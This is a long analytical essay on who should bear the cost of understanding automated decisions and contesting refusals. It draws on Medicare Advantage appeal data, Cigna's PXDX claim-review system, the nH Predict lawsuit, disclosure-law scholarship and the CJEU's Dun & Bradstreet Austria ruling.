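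Government auditors have looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. The figures for June 2024 come from two reports by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). One of them, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers skilled nursing facilities. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) presents the results side by side.

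| What the insurer refused | Period | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorisation | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facility | June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | June 2024 | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospital | June 2024 | 36% | 36% |
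| Marketplace, claims after in-network treatment | 2024 | under 1% | 34% |

Some of the gap between the first row and the last reflects what is at stake. A Medicare Advantage patient who loses may go without the treatment, whereas a Marketplace customer has already had it and is disputing the bill. Many Marketplace denials are also of a kind that people rarely appeal. Administrative problems such as duplicate or late claims made up 25% of the reasons insurers gave, "other" made up 36%, and lack of medical necessity only 5%. This also affects the odds of winning, because federal rules limit independent outside review to medical necessity denials, as the Commonwealth Fund points out.

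The survey's estimate that half of people appeal is far higher than the 0.3% in the Marketplace data, mostly because the two count different things. The survey covered refusals people had noticed and remembered, for care a doctor had recommended, while the insurers counted every denied claim.

Newer figures came out in August 2026, after the government had required insurers to post their 2025 results online. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from the largest companies. On appeal, insurers reversed 67% of refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in the managed plans of Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) and 43% on the Marketplaces. The 67% should not be read as a fall from 80.7%, because it covers only the largest insurers and only non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted the average by enrolment.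 Insurers did not have to say how many appeals they received, so one that posted a success rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or had none.

### How many uncontested refusals are wrong?

If insurers reverse four in five of the refusals that people appeal, it doesn't follow that four in five of the rest are wrong too. Politicians and campaigners have made this inference. In a 2023 letter to the insurer Cigna, reported by ProPublica, the US congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% for prior authorisation. If that was any guide to Cigna's other business, she wrote, customers were paying for care that their insurance should have covered.

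A lawsuit has made a similar figure famous. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance agreements. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and of good faith go forward. Social media posts say that the program has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s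 Where It Actually Stands* that the number comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, while only 0.2% of patients appealed. Nobody has proved either figure, and even if both are right, the 90% applies only to the one patient in 500 who appealed.

Appeal data alone leave the overall error rate almost completely unknown. Of every 100 Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, patients or doctors appealed 11 or 12, and the insurer reversed about nine. Nobody reviewed the other 88 or 89. Even if every reversal corrected a real error and every upheld refusal was sound, the error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the unreviewed refusals were right, to about 98%, if they were all wrong.

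There are good reasons to expect that the 88 were weaker cases than the 12:

- People with strong cases are more likely to appeal. That is what the condition *p* × *B* predicts, as long as they have some idea of *p*. The figures for care after hospital fit this, since the reversal rate falls as the share of refusals appealed rises. But it does not hold everywhere. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest share of refusals appealed (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51%).
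- Some refusals are paperwork faults. A doctor leaves out a test result, the insurer refuses, the doctor sends the result and the insurer approves. The first decision may have been right on what the insurer had. AHIP, the insurers' association, made this complaint about the inspector general's 2026 reports, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.
- Doctors file many of the appeals. They already know the medicine and have the records, so their learning cost is low and their odds are good. A patient who takes the insurer on alone should not expect an 80% chance.

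Insurers may also reverse a refusal for reasons unrelated to the merits. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. KFF suggests that insurers expecting few appeals may prefer to concede the ones they get.

A random sample of refusals, appealed or not, avoids most of these problems. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals of payment from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers, then excluded 70 that fell outside the study. Billing experts examined the files, and doctors reviewed those that depended on medical need. An estimated 13% of the refused authorisations met Medicare's rules, so traditional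 Medicare would probably have approved them.

So the true error rate was probably far below 80%, but many errors still went uncorrected. Medicare Advantage patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, so appeals can have corrected no more than about seven or eight of the 13 wrong refusals in every 100. That left at least five or six, minus any the insurers caught themselves. Applying the 80.7% reversal rate to the refusals that nobody appealed in 2024 gives 2.9 million errors, while applying the 13% error rate to all 4.1 million refusals gives about 530,000, including those corrected on appeal.

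The 13% figure is seven years old, and it may be too low or too high. It relies on the records that insurers supplied, so if a doctor sent thin notes for a patient who needed treatment, the reviewers would have counted the refusal as correct. But the government had not yet made clear how far insurers could add their own criteria, such as demanding an X-ray before a CT scan, so some of the refusals counted as wrong may have been permissible at the time. A rule that took effect in 2023 tightened the limits on such criteria.

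The error rate may also be much higher for particular kinds of care. For skilled nursing admissions, insurers reversed 17% of all refusals on appeal, and that leaves out any wrongful refusals that patients did not appeal. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients care they needed, and was concerned about those who did not appeal. naviHealth handled half of the admission requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed refusals. Lokken's case was about when a stay should end, not admission, so the figure does not confirm what the plaintiffs allege.

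Repeating the 2019 exercise every year would settle the matter, with independent doctors reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, separately for each type of care. The Medicare agency already examines samples of refusals in its audits, but as of 2022 it did not calculate an error rate from them. It would also help to know, for each reversal, who filed the appeal, whether the insurer received new evidence or only reviewed the old file again, and whether software had recommended the refusal. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, recommends that the agency collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor. The agency neither agreed nor disagreed. It has begun a pilot with more detailed reporting and expects to make this compulsory from 2027,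 but usable data are several years off.

### Why errors can be cheap for the deployer

The deployer's incentives also depend on how many people appeal. If the refusal of the invented €600 was wrong and the claimant appeals, the deployer has to pay the €600 and spends, say, €300 on handling the appeal. If she does not appeal, it keeps the money. When 5% of people appeal and all of them win, a wrong refusal costs the deployer €45 on average, compared with the €600 it would have paid by approving the claim. Wrong refusals in this example remain profitable until two thirds of people appeal. Fines, lost customers and bad publicity would lower that threshold, but only if someone notices the errors.

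In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's system for reviewing claims, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former staff. Reviewing a claim properly before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it easier to pay for cheap tests. It then drew up a list, called PXDX, of the tests it would accept for each diagnosis. Software flagged the mismatches, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PXDX is a matching rule, very different from a modern AI model, but any system that makes refusals cheaper gives an insurer more reason to refuse small claims.

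Cigna had also estimated, in one document, that 5% of people would contest a PXDX refusal. In 2014, when the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, it forecast in a presentation that the change would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna acknowledged that this would create "a negative customer experience", but added the test. Ron Howrigon, a former executive who had not worked on PXDX, said that from an insurer's point of view it made sense to "deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal".

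Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings and never stopped anyone from getting care, because the review came after the treatment. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work on PXDX, said the list picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that everyone benefits when insurers don't pay for unnecessary care. He may be right about many of those claims, but the documents do not include an independent check of how many refusals were correct.

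Patients saw only the resulting letter. Nick van Terheyden, a 58-year-old doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to cover it, writing that the test was not "medically necessary". The letter did not mention that software had compared the test with a list, a detail that would have given him something specific to dispute. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Few patients have his medical training, and $350 is a small sum to recover after seven months.

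An unclear notice helps the deployer because it raises the learning cost and leaves people with a poor idea of their chances. It can also hide mistakes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that some institutions may want this, because they could lose trust or face liability if an error were found.

### Obstruction or neglect

A deployer can benefit from confusion it didn't plan. It is obstructing if it keeps a notice unclear or an appeal difficult so that fewer people will contest decisions. It is being neglectful if it doesn't bother to fix the problem because other people bear the burden.

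The Cigna documents are evidence that the company knew few people would appeal and went ahead with a change it expected customers to dislike. They do not show that it wrote vague letters on purpose, and ProPublica does not describe any document that does. According to Potter, internal naviHealth papers set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm had projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. This was deliberate pressure to follow the algorithm, but it also does not show whether anyone tried to discourage patients from appealing.

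Evidence of neglect is easier to find. In the 2019 sample, 18% of the refused payments met both Medicare's rules and the insurer's own, and most of the mistakes came from staff who overlooked something or from badly configured software. One insurer refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because its reviewer had not seen the authorisation in the file. Another insurer's system was misprogrammed and treated an in-network physical therapist as out of network. The insurer noticed only when the HHS Office of Inspector General asked for the records, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other claims. The fault was surely unintentional, but it saved the insurer money, so the insurer had less reason to look for it.

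*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that some American states used algorithms to make decisions about people and failed to tell them a decision had been made, explain it adequately or say how to appeal.

Some cases could be either neglect or intent. When the government required insurers to post their 2025 prior authorisation results, KFF could not find the Marketplace figures of CVS, which had 5% of that market. In July 2026 the Medicare agency had to specify that a page does not count as public if people cannot reach it by navigating the website in the ordinary way. The best clue is probably what a deployer does next. If it learns that readers misunderstand its notice and could easily fix the wording but doesn't, neglect is no longer a very convincing explanation.

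### Who gives up first

The surveys point against the simple condition's prediction that poorer people should contest more because they lose less in earnings for each hour spent and €600 matters more to them. In a 2023 survey of insured adults under 65, Gupta (2024), in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*, found that among those who had not challenged an unexpected bill, over half of people on low incomes and over half of younger adults gave as a reason that they did not know their rights or whom to contact. Fierce Healthcare's *Many patients are hit with claims denials*, reporting on the same survey, adds that uncertainty was also highest among Hispanic adults.

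These reasons come from people who gave up and do not show how often each group appeals, so the order in which groups drop out is partly an inference. Still, they suggest that poorer people face more hours of learning, or never weigh the costs at all, because they do not know that they can appeal. Knowledge also varies by type of insurance. In a 2023 KFF survey, 58% of people on Medicare knew that they could appeal a refusal to an outside body, compared with 34% of Marketplace customers.

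The problem also arises outside insurance. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of people whose posts a social media platform had removed. Of those who answered, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how to, and others expected no reply.

Illness and lack of money also keep people from contesting decisions, because a win is worth less after a long wait. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, nearly 80% of the privately insured patients who had challenged a refusal of prior authorisation and received an answer had waited two weeks or more. The process is faster in Medicare Advantage, but the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, notes that 16% of appeals over long-term care hospitals took ten days or longer to decide, and these patients are among the sickest. Nursing home residents may be in the worst position. Insurers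 refused 40% of their requests for skilled nursing care in June 2024, compared with 11% for everyone else, and someone just out of hospital is not well enough to spend six hours on a letter.

People with unpaid bills may have to decide whether to pay before their appeal is settled. Some members of the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups said their doctor's office had threatened to send the debt to a collection agency while the insurer was still considering the appeal. Oscar, a man in his thirties whose insurer had refused to pay for laboratory tests, paid the bill because he was busy and did not know whether leaving it unpaid would damage his credit record.

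## Arguments over who should bear the cost

A clearer notice would save five hours for the claimant who was refused €600, but someone has to write and check it. She can work to understand the system on her own, the agency can do more of that work for her, or the public can pay someone else to do it. There are serious arguments for each option.

### Leaving it to the reader

People want to know different things. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) point out in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that some borrowers care about the interest rate and others about overdraft fees or the structure of the debt. Similarly, one refused claimant may want to know only whether to appeal, while another wants to know how to qualify next year. An explanation that tries to serve them all gives each a lot of information she doesn't need, whereas someone who bears the cost of her own understanding can stop when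 she knows enough.

Shortening the explanation creates a different problem, because it can leave out information the reader needs. American lenders have to state the annual percentage rate, a single figure meant to sum up the cost of a loan. *TMI?* (Bubb 2015) explains that this figure is not enough to choose a mortgage by, because the choice also depends on monthly payments, penalties and how soon the borrower expects to repay. Similarly, a letter that says "your score was 540 and we require 600" is easy to read but leaves out whether the bank calculated the 540 from the right facts.

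Explainable systems also cost money to build, and Grochowski, Jabłonowska and colleagues warn in *Algorithmic Transparency and Explainability for EU Consumer Protection* that consumers can bear this cost through higher prices, lower quality or fewer products. A borrower whose loan is approved then helps pay for explanations she didn't need. If people want different things from an explanation, summaries mislead and everyone pays for long explanations, it seems better to let each reader spend what she thinks her own case is worth.

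This argument treats the reader as a shopper, but a refused claimant cannot take her claim to a competing agency. She also has little choice about how much to know, since she needs whatever would show whether the refusal was right. Understanding a disclosure is also hardest for people who read slowly, work long hours or have never dealt with an appeal. Ben-Shahar and Schneider make this point themselves, complaining that disclosure "helps most those who need help least" and gives responsibility to people whom nobody has prepared for it.

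Those who think readers should bear the cost of understanding a disclosed AI system can argue that readers who are unable to bear it need advice or money, which society could provide without making every deployer write long explanations for everyone else. This is probably the best version of their position, but in making it they concede that some readers should not bear the cost.

### The case against mandated disclosure

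In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue against the whole practice of requiring companies or officials to give people standard information to help them decide well. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such requirements, on subjects from payday loans to dog breeding. They then surveyed the research on whether the requirements work and concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

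They argue that a disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies present it usably, and readers then read, understand and apply it, and that any of these steps can fail. A complete notice is too long to absorb, and a short one leaves out something important. Even if every notice were a sensible length, there would be too many of them. Bubb reports that they counted 49 separate disclosure documents at a typical American mortgage signing. They don't expect education to solve the problem either, because only about 15% of people who leave a retirement-saving seminar intending to change their investments do so.

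Some of the harms attributed to disclosure requirements could easily arise with AI. American courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive contract term, often on the ground that the company hid it. A customer who has signed a correct disclosure form loses that argument, even if she understood none of it. Similarly, a deployer that prints one line about AI at the bottom of a refusal could later argue that it had told the applicant everything it had to. Lawmakers may also consider a problem dealt with once they have required a notice about it.

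They suggest replacing information with advice from friends, experts and ratings, and with defaults that lead people to a sensible result unless they choose otherwise. The automatic independent review in Medicare Advantage is such a default, because it happens without the patient having to understand anything.

Bubb accepts much of the diagnosis but rejects the conclusion that lawmakers should presume against disclosure. He would test each requirement and keep those that work. When Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades, food-borne illness fell by 20%. A later study of grades in San Diego and New York City found no health benefit, but the inspections seem more to blame than the posting of grades. Nearly every San Diego restaurant had an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year was a poor predictor of its score the next.

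He also doubts that companies would disclose enough without a rule. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat salad dressings usually had them and high-fat dressings did not. After the labels became compulsory, sales of the fattest dressings fell significantly.

These successes are of limited use to someone contesting a decision. A diner who sees a C in a restaurant window can eat elsewhere, but a visa applicant cannot choose another immigration department. The failures are also only partly relevant, because most involve standard documents that people receive before a choice they would rather not think about. A decision notice is about something that has already happened to the reader, and it may contain facts she can check against her own life. So the sceptics have a strong case against relying on the public to read AI registers and bias audits, but a much weaker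 one against sending people the reasons for their own refusals. When Canada's immigration department tried attaching officers' notes to refusals, access requests from the first group to receive them fell by more than half, which suggests that applicants used the notes.

### Charging whoever can prevent the cost most cheaply

The argument for charging the discloser, usually the deployer, borrows from accident law. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed that the law should focus less on fault and place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the book that set out this approach the most important in its field in fifty years. Pardolesi and Tassone write in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that the aim is to minimise the sum of three costs: the cost of injuries and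 the precautions against them, the cost of spreading the losses, and the cost of running the system.

A misunderstood refusal can be treated as an accident of this sort:

1. The deployer chose the system and decided how complicated to make it, and the claimant had no say in either.
2. The deployer already has the records and the rules, which she would need hours to piece together.
3. The deployer can explain once what thousands of claimants would otherwise each work out separately.
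4. It can therefore prevent the misunderstanding at the lowest cost, and should pay for doing so.

The argument depends heavily on its third step, which in turn depends on the numbers. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same kind of unclear refusal, and a rewrite would save each of them five hours worth €20 an hour. The total saving is €1,000,000, five times the cost of the rewrite if it costs €200,000. Even if the deployer passed the entire cost on to the readers, each would pay €20 to save €100, so the worry about prices is weak here. With few enough readers or a small enough improvement, the rewrite would cost more than it saves.

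| Case | Value of the time saved | Cost of the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 readers save five hours each | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | Gain of €800,000 |
| 2,000 readers save five hours each | €200,000 | €200,000 | Breaks even |
| 1,000 readers save five hours each | €100,000 | €200,000 | Loss of €100,000 |
| 10,000 readers save one hour each | €200,000 | €200,000 | Breaks even |
| 10,000 people get the letter, but only 1,500 read it and save five hours | €150,000 | €200,000 | Loss of €50,000 |

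The table leaves out how long the new notice lasts. An agency with 1,000 readers a year would lose money in the first year but have saved money overall by the third, if the system didn't change in the meantime.

It also assumes that people would have spent the five hours. The €600 claimant would not, because she gives up when the notice is unclear. A clear notice lets her make an appeal that is worth €300 to her and costs €250, so she gains €50 from the rewrite, half the figure in the table. If every reader were like her, the rewrite would need 4,000 readers to break even. When she wins, the agency pays the money she receives, so the payment is not a net gain for the two of them combined. The benefit is a correct decision, which a count of hours does not measure.

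The "explain once" argument applies only to the part of a notice that is the same for everyone. If staff also spend €30 worth of time on each letter explaining the individual reasons, the rewrite needs about 2,860 readers to break even. If they spend €100 or more, it never breaks even.

Small deployers pay more per reader, a disadvantage that Ben-Shahar and Schneider note of disclosure duties generally. A lender that refuses 500 people would pay €400 per reader for the same rewrite. Lawmakers sometimes exempt small firms for this reason, and New York City's calorie-posting rule covers only restaurant chains with at least 15 outlets. A trade association could also write one notice for all its members, which would spread the cost over more readers.

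A regulator doesn't have to do all these calculations itself. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes asking only which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on the answer. If deployers had to compensate people misled by their notices, each could decide whether rewriting a notice would cost less than compensating them.

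The party best able to explain a refusal may not want to, because it saves money when nobody contests a wrong one. An agency that has to write explanations can write ones that satisfy the rule but help nobody. Calabresi's argument can still hold, because it is about who pays. The law could make the agency fund an independent explainer, or pay a fixed sum to everyone whose refusal a reviewer overturns. A fixed sum would be less precise than paying people for their actual hours but much cheaper to administer, and Calabresi's approach also includes administrative costs.

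Some facts are also easier to get from the person affected than from the deployer. The claimant knows better than anyone at the agency whether she changed jobs in March. If the notice tells her what the agency believed, she can check it in a minute.

### Faults that nobody has reason to look for

Suppose a benefits agency's software counts one type of income twice, costing 1,000 claimants €200 each. An expert could find the fault for €20,000, a tenth of the claimants' combined loss. But no single claimant will spend €20,000 to recover €200. Once one of them has published the fault, the other 999 can use the discovery without paying for it, so each has a reason to wait for someone else. Economists call such a discovery a public good, and that is the usual argument for paying for something out of taxes.

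The argument is stronger when a fault affects more people, because the investigation costs the same whether the fault affects 1,000 people or 100,000. Caputo (2026) argues similarly in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that officials can often reuse one evaluation of a government AI system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

Taxpayers may reasonably object to paying for this. If the state interprets every confusing system for free, deployers have less reason to build simple ones, and a bank's shareholders keep the profit from complexity while the public pays to have it explained. A levy on deployers would meet most of the objection. Over a million automated decisions, the €20,000 comes to two cents each. The levy would not guarantee competent review, though. New York's consumer department missed most of the potential problems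 in the bias audits it checked.

Some economists have argued that private expert readers do the same job without public money. They say a few careful customers read the small print and refuse bad terms, so companies offer everyone better ones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt this, arguing that sophisticated people skip the small print too, and that a company can give the few who read it a better deal without changing anyone else's. Comcast, the American cable company, let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they notified it within 30 days, but only those who had read the contract would know to do so.

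Health insurers separate patients in much the same way when they reverse refusals on appeal. A successful appeal gets the patient her treatment but does not help people who received the same kind of refusal and did not appeal.

The argument that experts can read disclosures on the public's behalf is stronger in areas where people cannot shop around. Charles Howland, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency, makes this argument in The Regulatory Review's *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad*. American law requires certain industries to report their use of toxic chemicals. Most neighbours of a chemical plant cannot interpret the reports, but they can ask a campaign group or another expert to do so. Ben-Shahar and Schneider suggest that such groups could get the information without a legal requirement. Howland answers that companies were generally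 unwilling to reveal it before the law made them, and that many had never collected it. Another essay in The Regulatory Review adds that having to report can prompt a firm to examine its own conduct.

Experts have also read disclosures about algorithms. Grochowski and colleagues describe how three Polish organisations studied the targeting of political advertising during national elections, using information that Facebook makes available to its users. Someone has to require the information before an expert can read it, so the reply seems right that disclosure is needed. But expert reading protects the other 999 claimants only if someone with power over the agency requires it to correct all 1,000 files.

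### Why neither side can do it alone

So far the arguments have treated understanding as a fixed amount of work that one party or another could take on. In the model that Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, built, it is something two people produce together. A sender puts effort *x* into explaining and a receiver puts effort *y* into following, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that the message gets through is

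*p* = *x* × *y*

Each side chooses its effort without seeing the other's and bears its own costs, which rise more and more steeply with effort. If either side does nothing, the chance of understanding is zero, however hard the other works.

The claimant's chance of understanding a notice is the product of her effort and the agency's, so each side's effort achieves more when the other's is higher. Suppose that understanding the notice is worth €600 to her, and that reading more closely would raise her effort from 0.5 to 0.6. If the agency's effort is 0.8, the closer reading adds 8 percentage points to her chance, which is worth €48. If the agency's effort is 0.4, it adds 4 points, worth €24. If the closer reading takes time she values at €30, she does it in the first case but not the second. An agency that expects her to read less has less reason to write well, so it cuts its own effort, and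 hers falls again. If getting started also has a cost, communication can collapse suddenly once the stakes drop below some level. Leaving all the work to readers may therefore lead them to read less.

In the model, the sender makes an effort because it gains when the receiver is persuaded. An agency that has refused a claim gains nothing when the claimant discovers that the refusal was wrong. Dewatripont and Tirole do not discuss refusals, but their equations suggest that the agency will make almost no effort unless it has a stake in the claimant's understanding, such as a fine or a payment when readers misunderstand. The claimant should then make more effort too.

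Making the agency do all the work can also backfire. Dewatripont and Tirole consider a case in which the chance of success depends on the sum of the two sides' efforts, so one side's effort can replace the other's. Each side then does less as the other does more. This is harmless if the agency is stating a rule that the claimant would otherwise have had to look up, but harmful if she stops checking facts that only she knows.

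In the model, the receiver can also end up worse off because she trusts the sender more. When she only has to accept or reject the sender's recommendation, she may trust the sender enough to accept without reading, and then the sender has no reason to explain. Suppose that accepting a correct refusal leaves a claimant €100 better off than appealing without reading it, while accepting a wrong one leaves her €300 worse off. She should accept without reading if she is more than 75% sure that the refusal is right. A strict disclosure law might raise people's confidence from 70% to 80% simply by making notices look dependable. They would then stop reading, and the agency could stop putting effort into its explanations.

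Once she decides to contest the refusal, trust is not enough, because she needs to understand the reasons well enough to argue with them. Dewatripont and Tirole make the same distinction between trusting and understanding for people who have to defend a proposal to colleagues or a board.

Sending more information is different from explaining better. In one account, patent attorneys cite masses of mildly relevant patents so that examiners, who are short of time, will miss the most relevant ones. A rule that measured disclosure by pages or data fields would let a deployer hide the reason for a refusal in the same way. A better rule would test whether a sample of readers reaches the right answer.

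The psychological evidence they cite fits the model. People think harder about a message that affects them personally or that they expect to have to explain to a friend, and less hard when they share the job of evaluating it with others. Those experiments were about persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal letters. For wrong inputs, though, multiplication is close to a literal description, because finding the error takes both the agency's knowledge of what income it recorded and the claimant's knowledge of what she earned.

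### Three hard cases

A bank may use a credit score whose formula the developer keeps as a trade secret. Leaving the work of understanding to the reader fails here, since she could spend a hundred hours on it and learn nothing about the formula. But the developer has a real interest in secrecy. Grochowski and colleagues point out that whatever a firm reveals to consumers it also reveals to competitors, which may make its investment less worthwhile.

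A developer's trade secret in a lending formula does not cover the income and debts that a bank recorded for a loan applicant, so the bank can still let her check those figures for errors. Finding a fault in the formula itself requires someone to inspect the model in confidence, and the argument for public funding is strongest for this kind of inspection. A public inspector can learn only as much as its legal powers and technical skill allow, and the applicant has to trust its findings.

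The argument for making the discloser bear the cost assumes that the discloser knows how the system works, so it is weaker when even the developer cannot fully explain the system. Grochowski and colleagues note that the best-performing systems are often the least explainable. They think consumers can still sometimes get a satisfactory explanation of a single outcome, but the loan experiments described earlier show that such explanations may prove little.

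Calabresi's argument still has some force, because the deployer chose this system and could have chosen another. Canada's immigration department kept its decision tree for that reason. A simpler system can be less accurate, however. Suppose an opaque model would spare 200 people a wrong refusal of €600, a benefit of €120,000, but 10,000 refused claimants would each spend an extra hour on the notice, a loss of €200,000 at €20 an hour. On these figures the simpler model is better, but the opaque one would be better if it prevented more than 333 wrong refusals.

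Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions, which would keep the duty on the deployer without requiring it to explain what it can't. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A bank that cannot trace how a neural network reached its answer may still be able to justify refusing a loan. If it can't, it has no good basis for refusing. The drawback is that a person has to examine the file and may be tempted to find reasons for whatever the machine decided.

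Public testing doesn't depend on an explanation. Reviewing a random sample of refusals, as the American inspector general did, gives an error rate, but the individual applicant still won't know whether her refusal was an error. She can add evidence that the system never had.

The position that readers should bear the cost is weakest when the affected person cannot read the language of the notice. She may not know that the letter is a refusal or that it sets a deadline, so she cannot judge how much time or money to spend on understanding it. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, two parties who share less language both put in less effort, and below some point they stop communicating.

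The case for a deployer paying for translation depends on how many people read the notice in each language. If a legally checked translation of the standard text costs €3,000 and saves each reader €100, it pays for itself at 30 readers. It would not pay for itself with five readers, but giving each of them a €60 call with an interpreter would cost €300 and save them €500 in total. The individual reasons differ in every letter, so the cost of translating or interpreting them recurs each time. A small language community may also deal with a dozen agencies, each of which sees only a handful of its members. One publicly run interpreting service that charges the agencies for its use could then be cheaper than a dozen separate arrangements. Even with an interpreter, the claimant still has to check facts that only she can confirm, such as whether she ever worked for the employer the agency has on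 file.

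## How current law divides the cost

Few laws place the whole burden of understanding on one party. Usually a deployer must provide some written information, the affected person must ask for anything further, and a public body can punish deployers that break the rules. Laws differ on who must provide the information, what form it must take, who must ask for more, and who can enforce the duty. European data protection law has the strictest requirements on form, largely because one Austrian customer persisted with her case.

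### Five years over a €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified in court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments. The assessment rated her as unable to pay that amount.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. It also lets them put their view to a human and contest the decision. A phone company that buys in a score may know very little about how the seller calculated it. But the Court of Justice of the European Union had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Richard de la Tour (2024),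 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarised that ruling when he advised the Court on CK's case as its Advocate General. CK could therefore demand an explanation from the company that had scored her. Getting one was harder, as the account in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) makes clear:

1. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.
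2. The company went to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding to what it had already told her. On 23 October 2019 the court found that it had broken the GDPR, because it had neither explained the assessment nor properly justified its silence. That decision became final.
3. CK applied to the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused, on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling.
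4. She sued in Vienna's Administrative Court. It appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her, and in February 2022 it referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice.
5. The Court of Justice suspended the case for over a year to wait for the SCHUFA ruling, and gave judgment on 27 February 2025.

By then the company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, which made no sense given the operator's refusal over €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information was false. Even a careful reading of it would not have told CK why the operator had turned her down.

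The expert wanted the company to give her the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted it to provide details of at least 25 comparable people it had scored at around the same time, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a concise and easily understood form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to satisfy that duty, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from it. So a company cannot meet its obligation by sending the customer everything it has and leaving her to work through it. In the terms of Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the Court requires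 effort from the sender.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation seldom shows on its own that a refusal was wrong. But the Court also pointed out that CK has a separate right to see the data the company held and check that they are correct, and a right of access to the profile it actually used. It held that the company must explain why that profile differed from the "equal weighting" score it had sent her. A customer who has the records, the real score and the reason for a discrepancy is in a good position to find an error.

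Trade secrets were the company's main defence, and Austrian law generally denied access wherever it would reveal one. The Court ruled that a country cannot settle the question in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This moves part of the cost to the public, since an official now has to read the formula. The customer may still never see it, and the Vienna court had warned that she might then be unable to check the company's account. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how agencies weight their data.

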